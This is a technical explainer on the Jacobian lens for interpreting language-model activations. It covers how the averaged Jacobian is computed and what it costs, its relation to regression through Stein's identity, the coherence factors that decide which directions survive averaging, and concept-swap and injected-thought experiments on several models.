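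The sparse decomposition can give different words from the top of the ranked list. Suppose three tokens have the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the activation is $(4,0,1)$. The inner products are 4, 3.2 and 1, so the first two tokens rank highest. The second scores well only because its vector is similar to the first. The decomposition uses four units of the first vector and one of the third, which reconstructs the activation exactly. A ranked list can therefore fill up with near-synonyms, while the decomposition tends to include only one of them.

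Gurnee and colleagues based their choice of $k = 25$ on a measurement, though they call it "somewhat arbitrary". They kept adding J-lens vectors to the decomposition until another one improved it less than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was close to zero in the first third of the model and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained, so most of the information in an activation lies outside the J-space.

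Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them appeared among the top 25 tokens of the readout at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read appeared at a time. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. In that case, the category appears in the readout as a list of its members, so a word's presence there is not evidence that the model has seen that word.

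### Backward passes and random vectors

Neural network software normally computes products with the Jacobian $J$ rather than the whole matrix at once. Backpropagation starts from a chosen vector $r$ at the output and returns $r^\top J$, a weighted sum of the rows of $J$. If $r$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the result is row $i$.

For each prompt, the pseudocode from Gurnee and colleagues runs the model forward once and then backward $d$ times, once for each output coordinate. Each backward pass starts with a 1 in that coordinate at every target position, so it adds up the effects on all of them. The pass also goes through every earlier layer, so it gives one row of each layer's matrix. The program then averages over source positions and prompts.

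Starting from a single token's $u$ instead gives that token's J-lens vector with one backward pass per prompt. Computing the whole matrix takes $d$ passes per prompt but covers the entire vocabulary.

Random vectors can reduce the number of passes. Let the entries of $r$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A backward pass returns $r^\top J$, and multiplying by $r$ again gives a full matrix whose expected value is correct:

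$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,(r^\top J)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r r^\top\big]J=J.$$

For the matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ give

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither is close to the right answer, but their average is exactly right. With random draws, the errors do not cancel exactly, but the error in the average shrinks as the number of vectors grows.

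*jspace-lenses*, an open replication, uses this approach for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 32 random vectors and 1,000 prompts. Activations in that model have 4,096 coordinates, so 32 passes per prompt would be 128 times fewer than the exact method needs. But by a rough calculation, 32 new vectors for each of 1,000 prompts would leave a random error about 36% as large as the matrix itself, even if every prompt had the same Jacobian. Drawing new vectors for each prompt also matters, because reusing the same 32 would give a matrix of rank 32 at most, which could distinguish only 32 independent directions however many prompts were used.

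*Q-WAM* (2026) uses random vectors in the same way to estimate a related matrix for models that control robots, reducing the number of backward passes per input from 448 to 12. A researcher who wants to read only one activation can avoid building the matrix, as Rohweder and colleagues do, by computing the product of a Jacobian and a vector directly with a fixed number of passes.

### What it costs

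The exact method can be slow even on a small model. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer reports that one prompt took 22.4 seconds on a single L4 GPU with GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and activations with 1,024 coordinates. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take about 6.2 hours.

The estimation error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The error was about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

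The method has nevertheless been practical for much larger models. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens, computed from 250 prompts, for a model with roughly 950 billion parameters. Handling 64 output coordinates together reduced the backward passes per prompt from 6,144 to 96 larger ones. The lens has one matrix for each of 65 layers, or about 2.5 billion numbers in total.

The J-lens needs much less text than the tuned lens, but its savings in computation are less clear. The paper's 1,000 prompts contain 128,000 tokens, about 1/500 of the 65 million that Belrose and colleagues used to train tuned lenses. But for a model with 4,096 coordinates, the exact method sends each of those tokens backward through the network 4,096 times.

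Using a finished lens takes much less computation than producing it. On GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* estimates that reading one layer with the full vocabulary adds 17% to the computation for each generated token. Tracking 1,000 chosen tokens at five layers adds less than 2%, because the researcher can compute the tokens' J-lens vectors in advance and take only inner products while the model runs.

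### Choices inside the formula

Gurnee and colleagues tested several versions of the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often the lens found a known intermediate concept, such as the unstated first step of a two-step question, and how much the model's output changed when they removed that concept's direction from the activations.

| Choice | Default for Sonnet 4.5 | Alternatives | What they found |
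|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Second to last | Last | The last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens |
| Attention pattern | Free to change | Frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of removing a direction |
| Target positions | Current and later | Current only, or later only | Fairly consistent results |
| Combining prompts | Mean | Median | Fairly consistent results |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Ten are enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses |
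| Kind of text | Like pretraining data | Narrower text, or some positions left out | No meaningful improvement |

The J-lens targets the second-to-last layer by default, although the formula refers to the final layer. Stopping there slightly improved the search for intermediate concepts. The researchers suggest that the last block may be specialised for adjusting next-token predictions and contain less meaning. The readout still applies $W_U$ as if the last block had already run, so for that block the default J-lens makes the same assumption about shared coordinates as the logit lens.

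Freezing attention excludes some effects from the derivative. An attention module uses vectors called queries and keys to compute attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others, and vectors called values to carry the content. Normally, a small change in an activation can affect both the weights and the content. The frozen version blocks derivatives through the queries and keys, so it measures changes in the content moved between positions while holding the attention weights fixed.

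The choice of target positions matters for a similar reason. Including only the current position gives the result closest to the logit lens, while including only later positions isolates the activation's effect on later text. The researchers also considered leaving out positions with unusually large activations and prompts with unusually large Jacobians, since a few extreme values can dominate a mean.

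These checks are good evidence that the lens's overall performance on Sonnet 4.5 does not depend on one lucky setting. They are weaker evidence that the directions stay the same, since two lenses can find the same number of concepts with somewhat different vectors. The tests of different texts, in particular, only checked for improvements over the default. Gurnee and colleagues propose a more direct comparison, in which two J-spaces count as close if they approximate the model's real activations about equally well, but the individual vectors could still differ completely.

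Other researchers have made different choices, so two people who report "the J-lens" for the same model may be using different directions. The measurements on GPT-2 medium used Wikipedia text and left out the first 16 positions of each prompt. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* also used Wikipedia text, and took its derivatives from a version of the model with weights compressed to about four bits. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) averaged 768 Jacobians per model from 96 prompts, which included poems and Wikipedia articles in six languages, and measured effects only one token ahead. Petrowitsch and colleagues' J++-lens averages separately within eight clusters of activations, then combines the results with chosen weights. *REVEAL* treats the layers, the excluded positions and the method of averaging as properties of each fitted lens.

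### Averaged Jacobians for single relations

Averaging Jacobians to interpret a language model is older than the J-lens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used the idea to study relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its activation for Miles Davis to a final vector that predicts "trumpet". The researchers approximated this step with

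$$\text{LRE}(s)=\beta W s+b,$$

where $s$ is the activation for the subject, $W$ is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the relation and $b$ is the average constant term. The number $\beta$ makes $W$ steeper, because the plain average underestimated how much the final vector changes.

On GPT-J, the approximation gave the same answer as the model more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations tested. It did much worse on others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, even though the test counted only examples that the model itself got right. The model evidently retrieves some facts by a process that no single matrix describes well.

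A linear regression trained on the same eight examples matched the model less often. One likely reason is that eight pairs of vectors are too few to determine most of the matrix's millions of entries, whereas each Jacobian supplies a value for every entry. This would also help explain why a J-lens can work with as few as ten prompts.

The relation maps depend on more human input than the J-lens. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues wrote a prompt, collected pairs such as Miles Davis and trumpet, and searched for the best layer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the constant from the formula and used the average Jacobian alone. On GPT-J and Llama-7b, this worked nearly as well for relations between forms of a word. The J-lens has the same form, but Gurnee and colleagues average over general text and many output positions, so the result is not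 tied to one relation.

Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as people or countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". One version first subtracts each reference entity's activation from that of the entity under study. This version was sensitive to the choice of references. When the entity is a French person, a Spanish reference makes "French" more prominent and a French reference makes it less prominent. The version without subtraction did not degrade in this way when the references shared the entity's language, which suggests that the subtraction caused most of the problem.

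### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took the opposite approach to averaging and looked for a matrix that reproduces the model's output exactly on one input. Many of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply their input by a number that itself depends on the input. Swish, for example, is a function that some MLPs use:

$$\text{Swish}(x)=x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x).$$

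Golden's method computes the sigmoid, the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as usual, but treats them as constants when taking the derivative. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and adding the products gives the model's final vector.

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Like the J-lens, the method needs no extra training, but its matrices are inaccurate for inputs even slightly different from the one that produced them. A researcher therefore has to compute them again for every prompt, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

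The detached Jacobian better accounts for the output that the model has already produced, while the ordinary Jacobian better predicts what happens when someone changes the activation. For example, Swish has a value of 0.731 at $x=1$. The detached derivative there is also 0.731, so multiplying it by $x$ gives exactly the right output, while the ordinary derivative gives 0.928. If $x$ increases from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.031. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.928, which is closer than the detached derivative's prediction of 0.731.

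Exact reconstruction is also a weak test of a matrix, because infinitely many matrices turn one given vector into another. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix that does this, because every part of it comes from the model's own operations on that input. The earlier ReLU example needs no freezing, because the ordinary Jacobian at $(2,0)$ already gives the correct output, $(2,4)$. The J-lens loses that accuracy only when it averages in the positions where $h_1$ is negative.

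## When an average derivative equals a trained regression, and what averaging leaves out

The J-lens averages derivatives and has no target to match. Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the matrix learned by a linear regression trained to predict the model's final vectors. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two matrices generally differ. Averaging can also cancel out an effect that changes direction from one context to the next.

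### From an average slope to a regression

Let $h$ be an activation and let $f(h)$ be the average of the final vectors at the same position and later ones, treated for now as a function of $h$ alone. A linear regression looks for the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ that make the average squared distance between $f(h)$ and $Wh+b$ as small as possible. The best matrix is

$$W^*=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

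The first factor measures how the output and the activation vary together, and the second corrects for correlations among the activation's coordinates. This formula involves no derivatives and holds for any distribution in which $\text{Cov}(h)$ has an inverse.

The link to derivatives is easiest to see when $h$ is a single number with probability density $p(h)$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$:

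$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)]=\int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh=-\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh .$$

This step requires $f(h)\,p(h)$ to shrink to zero as $h$ becomes very large or very negative. Multiplying and dividing by $p(h)$ turns the last integral back into an average:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)]=-\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)],\qquad s(h)=\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)} .$$

Statisticians call $s$ the score function, which is unrelated to a token's score. The function is positive where the density rises and negative where it falls.

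Up to this point, any smooth density that is positive everywhere will do. The Gaussian is special because its score function is a straight line, $s(h)=-(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Substituting it gives Stein's identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\text{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\text{Var}(h)} .$$

The right-hand side is the regression slope. The same steps work for vectors, one output coordinate and one input coordinate at a time, and give $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=W^*$.

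If the two coordinates in the earlier ReLU example were jointly Gaussian, then for each corpus a regression with unlimited data would give the same matrix as averaging the Jacobians.

### A cubic with two different slopes

The function $f(h)=h^3$ has derivative $3h^2$. If $h$ is standard normal, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]=3$. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^3\cdot h]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]=\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which is also 3.

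Now let $h$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, which gives the same mean and variance as before. The derivative is 3 at both points, so its average is still 3. But cubing leaves both numbers unchanged, so the regression line fits the data perfectly with a slope of 1.

Both slopes are correct, but the regression predicts the output for activations that actually occur, while the derivative predicts how the output changes when someone changes an activation slightly. For example, moving $h$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $h^3$ by 0.331. The derivative predicts an increase of 0.3, and the regression predicts only 0.1.

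The regression slope can also be larger than the average derivative. Whenever $h$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative of the cubic is 3 and the regression slope is 3 plus the excess kurtosis of $h$, so the slope is larger when the excess kurtosis is positive. Excess kurtosis also helps independent component analysis find rare concepts.

| Distribution of $h$ | Average derivative of $h^3$ | Regression slope |
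|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
| $+1$ or $-1$, equally often | 3 | 1 |
| 0 in 90% of cases, otherwise $\pm\sqrt{10}$ | 3 | 10 |

Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap. They write the score function as its Gaussian part plus a remainder, $s(h)=-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)+r(h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

$$W^*-\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

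The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian, because then $r$ is zero. It is also zero if $f$ is linear, whatever the distribution, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. A large gap therefore requires both a nonlinear network and non-Gaussian activations.

Strictly, the formula does not cover the case of $+1$ and $-1$, since two isolated points have no smooth density. Replacing each point with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 gives a smooth density, and the slopes remain far apart, at 3.03 and 1.05.

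### Real activations are not Gaussian

Ostrow and colleagues object to this explanation of the J-lens in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The last row of the table shows how much heavy tails can matter.

Yan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and measured its size at each layer of Qwen3-8B. They estimated the gap between $W^*$ and the averaged Jacobian, and the error that even the best linear map makes because the remaining layers are nonlinear. Both errors shrank in layers closer to the output, as did the measured error of the lens as a whole. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the J-lens works poorly in early layers.

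The trend fits their explanation, but it does not show that later activations are closer to Gaussian. With fewer layers left, $f$ is closer to linear, which would shrink both errors even if the distribution stayed the same. They also predict the total by adding the two squared errors, which is exact only when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. Otherwise, the gap should be weighted more heavily along directions in which the activations vary more.

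Even with Gaussian activations, the average derivative and the regression can differ, because a final vector depends on the activations at every earlier position. The Jacobian for one position holds the others fixed, but a regression on that position does not, which can cause omitted-variable bias. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two numbers that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. A regression on the first number gives a slope of 1, although changing that number alone would not affect the output.

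Guo and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They took directions from sparse autoencoders and used regression to predict the log-probability of the right answer from the last token's activation along each direction. They compared the regression slope with the average derivative along the same direction. The median derivative was 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the slope, depending on the model. The typical error from non-Gaussian activations combined with nonlinearity was 58% to 92% of the slope, and the typical error from omitted variables was 41% to 59%. When they moved the activations slightly along a second set of directions, the model's response matched the derivative almost exactly.

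Those percentages show that a trained slope and an average derivative can differ by a factor of 20 or more in a real model. They don't measure how far the J-lens is from a trained regression. Each regression here used a single direction and three to eleven similar prompts, so it omitted far more than a regression on whole activations from a large corpus would.

The objection therefore refutes the general claim that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final vectors, although the claim may be roughly true near the output. The J-lens can still be interpreted as the average effect of a small change, since that requires no assumption about the distribution. The formula for the gap also still holds as long as the activations have a smooth density over the whole space, which they don't if they lie on a thin surface inside it.

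### A different target from the tuned lens

Even with perfectly Gaussian activations, Stein's identity would not make the J-lens equal to the tuned lens. The regression in the identity predicts final vectors, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final probabilities, as Petrowitsch and colleagues also note. The tuned lens matches these probabilities only at the current position, while the default J-lens also includes effects on later positions.

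Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and a lens misestimates the difference between their scores by 1. The squared error is 1 whatever the scores are. If the true difference is 0, the model gives each token a probability of 50%, and the lens gives one of them 73%. If the true difference is 7 and the lens estimates 6, the likelier token's probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The tuned lens's loss is more than 180 times larger in the first case, so its training gives much more weight to contexts where the model is undecided.

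### What gives a direction weight in the average

Ostrow and colleagues propose a different explanation of what the J-lens finds, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Their question is how strongly the averaged matrix responds to a change along a direction $v$ of length one. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from the source position to the position $\tau$ tokens later, and let $\mathbb{E}_c$ and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ be averages over contexts and over later positions. They define three quantities:

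$$a(v)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert,$$

$$\rho_\tau(v)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K(c,\tau)v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert},\qquad
\rho_c(v)=\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K(c,\tau)v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K(c,\tau)v\rVert}.$$

The magnitude, $a$, is the average size of the effect, whichever way the effect points. The lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, measures how well the effects on different later tokens agree with one another. The context coherence, $\rho_c$, measures how well the effects agree across contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. When the three quantities are multiplied, the denominators cancel:

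$$\lVert Jv\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where $J$ is the averaged Jacobian. A direction therefore gets a large weight in the lens only if its effects are strong, similar from token to token and similar from context to context.

A document's topic has high lag coherence because it affects many later words in much the same way, whereas the effect of a word's grammatical class changes from one word to the next. To illustrate context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues imagine a prompt that includes the rule "today is opposite day", which would change how the model must use many of its concepts.

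The weights also determine the J-lens vectors of individual tokens. A singular value decomposition writes the averaged Jacobian as $J=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $\sigma_i$ is the weight of direction $v_i$ and $u_i$ is the direction of its effect on the final vector. If $w$ is a token's row of $W_U$, written as a column, the token's J-lens vector is

$$J^\top w=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top w)\,v_i .$$

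So each J-lens vector is a mixture of the directions that remain after averaging, with the most weight on those whose effects point toward the token.

### Strong effects that cancel

Suppose a model has two equally common contexts, with Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their average is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

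The first coordinate has a magnitude of 1 and a context coherence of 1, so its weight is 1. The second has a magnitude of 2 but a context coherence of 0, so its weight is 0. A token whose row of $W_U$ is $(0,1)$ therefore has a J-lens vector of zero. The lens cannot detect that token in any activation, even though the second coordinate strongly affects the token's score in both contexts.

The result depends on how often each context appears in the corpus. If the first context were three times as common as the second, the second coordinate's average effect would be $(3\times 2-2)/4=1$, the same as the first coordinate's.

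Training would not necessarily solve this, because a regression on both contexts together also gives a slope of zero if the second coordinate varies independently of the context. The problem comes from using one matrix for contexts that need different ones.

Because of the residual stream, part of the J-lens cannot cancel in this way. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector at each position, so the Jacobian from a position to itself is the identity matrix plus the later layers' contributions. If those contributions cancel across contexts, only the identity remains, and that part of the average acts like the logit lens. The Jacobians from one position to a later one have no identity term, so their effects can cancel completely.

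None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along a direction. In the example, the first coordinate could account for almost none or almost all of the variance in the activations, and the averaged matrix would be the same. Ostrow and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the variance along a selected direction can be arbitrarily small or large. The small share of the variance that Gurnee and colleagues found in the J-space is compatible with this result, but a much larger share would have been too.

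### Tests on four open models

An average can also look unlike the matrices that went into it. Suppose one matrix stretches the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and another does the reverse. Their average stretches both coordinates by 2.5, so it no longer has the strong and weak directions that each original matrix had. When Ostrow and colleagues plotted the singular values of individual Jacobians from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B, those of the averaged Jacobian were distinctly different.

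They then tested their three factors on the same models. For the middle layer of each, they fitted a J-lens on 512 Wikipedia articles, took its 50 directions with the largest weights and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. They compared these directions with random ones and with three sets computed from the activations alone:

- principal components
- slow features, along which activations change least from one token to the next
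- dynamical components, whose past values best predict their future values

The J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, and all three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. The other methods' directions were much less ordered. Principal components came closest to the J-lens in magnitude, and on Qwen3 14B they matched it after the fifth direction.

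Some of this success follows from the definition of the top J-lens directions, which are the ones with the largest product of the three factors on the fitting text, while the other methods don't use the model's output. The ordering also carried over from Wikipedia to recipes and contracts, which is more informative because the ordering could have been specific to the fitting text. But the test covers only one layer of each model and one fitting corpus, and it concerns the singular vectors of the matrix, not the J-lens vectors that researchers use to read words.

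### Tests on a toy transformer

Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language so that they could vary one factor at a time. In this language, three hidden states each move around a ring of eight places. About 20% of tokens show the positions of all three states, and the rest are blank, so a model must track the states between sightings to predict the next token well. The researchers mathematically derived the J-lens of an ideal predictor and used it to forecast the order in which the three states would appear among the transformer's J-lens directions.

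To change the magnitude, they varied how often a state jumps to a random place. The more often the state jumps, the sooner a sighting becomes useless and the less it affects later predictions. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in every training run.

To change the lag coherence, they kept one state still while the others moved two or four places per token. Seeing a moving state implies something different for each later token, so its effects partly cancel. The predicted lag coherences were 1, 0.35 and 0.24. The order again matched the prediction in every run at the first layer tested, and in all but one run at the second.

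To test context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues used states with only two places. They sometimes displayed the wrong place, and the previous token indicated whether to reverse it. A state displayed in reverse half the time should have a context coherence of 0, as in the example with two Jacobians. The order again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier, and the transformer's coherence for that state was much higher than 0. They suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that does not depend on context. If larger models do the same, cancellation may be less of a problem in practice than the theory implies.

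The theory also predicts the jump probability at which two kinds of state should swap places in the ranking. A state that stays still but often jumps at random has a lower magnitude and a higher lag coherence than one that moves steadily and rarely jumps. In the ideal predictor's lens, the swap occurred exactly at the predicted probability, and in the transformers' lenses it occurred within about 0.07 of it. This is good evidence that the three factors determine what the lens finds when the underlying states are known, but in a large language model they are not known.

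### Other ways to combine Jacobians

Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses that recover effects with low lag coherence. These lenses multiply each effect by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging over later tokens. With $\omega=\pi$, the multiplier alternates between $-1$ and $+1$, so the effects $-2,+2,-2,+2$, which have a plain average of zero, average to 2 after the multiplication. On the toy transformer, different values of $\omega$ brought out the states that moved at the matching speed. The researchers suggest that these lenses could pick out fast-changing information such as syntax.

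The simplest way to avoid cancellation across contexts is to compute the Jacobian separately for each activation instead of averaging. *How to track your tangent space* compares this exact Jacobian with the averaged one on prompts with known target words, such as the word for an unstated intermediate step. The table gives the target word's median rank under each method, written as average/exact, and lower ranks are better.

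| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Two-step factual questions | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Text in several languages | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Corrected spelling of a typo | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
| Rhyme in a couplet | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Unstated emotions, genres and similar ideas | 2,658 / 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 / 2,247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |

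The exact Jacobian did better than the average on arithmetic in all three models, as we would expect if the effect of an intermediate number depends on the calculation around it. However, there were only 25 arithmetic prompts, and the comparison does not test cancellation directly. The average did better on two-step questions, languages and typos. One possible reason is that the exact Jacobian's readout was closer to the final output in every model, so it may have shown the answer rather than the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

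The J++-lens is a compromise that averages within clusters of activations. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, its developers, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, allow negative weights on the clusters' matrices. If clustering separated the two contexts in the example above, weights of $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ would restore the second coordinate and remove the first. But the lens still has only one matrix per layer, so it would read the second coordinate with the wrong sign in one of the two contexts.

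Squaring also prevents effects from cancelling. *JLD* (2026) describes a lens for image models that averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, $gg^\top$, over 100 unlabelled images and keeps the 64 strongest directions. Applied to the two Jacobians in the example, the same idea means averaging $J^\top J$, which gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate now ranks first. In tests on 153 small image distortions, changes along the lens's directions were much better than raw activation changes at predicting which distortions would most affect the encoder's output. But squaring discards the sign, so such a lens can show that a direction matters without showing which tokens it makes more likely.

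## What interventions along computed directions show

An averaged Jacobian estimates how a model's output would respond to a change in an activation, so the obvious test is to change one. But a good result can be almost guaranteed. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that raises the score of "Rugby" most on average, so if a model says "Rugby" after a researcher adds the vector, the result mostly confirms the calculation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that some such link should be expected by construction. Experiments are more informative when the vector's definition does not determine the outcome. For example, the definition of the vector for "ant" does not guarantee that intervening with it will change a model's answer to a question about the number of legs.

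### Testing the prediction itself

Adding a word's J-lens vector should almost automatically make the model favor that word, but this can fail because a derivative describes very small changes and an average may not apply to a given prompt. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports this test on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers added the vectors of 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each network and scored 1,500 candidate words. In 18 models, 92% to 100% of the words rose to first place when their own vectors were added. In Qwen3-8B only 52% did, but steering at a later layer raised this to 98.7%.

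They also predicted the effect on each of the other words from the inner product of the two words' J-lens vectors. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when they shuffled the words. The averaged derivative therefore predicts the side effects of an actual intervention fairly well, but this does not show that a model uses these directions when no one intervenes.

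### Swapping what the model reports

Most of the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source and target words, $v_s$ and $v_t$. The swap first finds the amounts of the two vectors that best match the activation, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It then exchanges the two amounts:

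$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two entries of $c$. Suppose $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h=(3,0,5)$. The activation contains 3 units of the source and none of the target, so the swap gives $(1.8,2.4,5)$. The third coordinate, which neither vector touches, stays the same. If the activation contained only 0.2 units of the source, the swap would hardly change it.

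The swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby" was one example from a larger test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covered 14 categories. The researchers always swapped in an item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping J-lens vectors put the new item among the top five in 88% of trials.

To test whether another direction for the same concept would work just as well, the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they rescaled all the changes to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping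 the remainder.

The circularity problem applies to this contrast too. Suppose a word's score is the second coordinate of the activation, so that its J-lens vector is $(0,1)$, and the concept vector is $(3,1)$. The part along the J-lens vector has only 10% of the squared length but all of the effect on the score, because the remainder, $(3,0)$, doesn't change the second coordinate. If the later layers were linear, the J-lens part would always account for the whole effect in a split of this kind. The result could still have been different if a derivative averaged over ordinary text did not apply to these prompts.

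Even the remainder's 5% might have depended on the J-space, because later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space. To test this, the researchers recorded the relevant J-lens coordinates during an ordinary run, then repeated the swap while resetting those coordinates to their recorded values at every position and layer. This control, called clamping, reduced the remainder's effect to zero.

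Clamping is weak evidence when the word is one the model is about to say. In the last few layers, a word's J-lens vector nearly coincides with its row of $W_U$, so holding the coordinate fixed there almost fixes the word's score, regardless of the path the information took through the model.

A second experiment depends less on the definition. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. While the model read this message, they added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning". The model named the injected concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, although the J-lens averages over all later positions and so would predict that the word becomes somewhat more likely at each of them. The vector therefore behaved like information the model could use when asked, not a constant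 push toward a word. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector itself, while the rest of the concept vector rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

### Swapping steps the model never says

In the next experiment, the swapped word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". In another example, the model planned to end a line of verse with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light", it wrote "the morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that the model used the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

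On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken step made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 70% of trials on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this simpler explanation, the researchers also swapped the answers' own vectors and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as we would expect if the model uses "spider" to find "8".

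They also repeated the split into a J-space part and a remainder on 90 two-step prompts. This time the concept vector was the average activation over prompts that implied the same intermediate step with different clues, minus the average over all intermediate steps. The J-space part explained about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Reported item reaches the top five | Two-step answer becomes the top choice |
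|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
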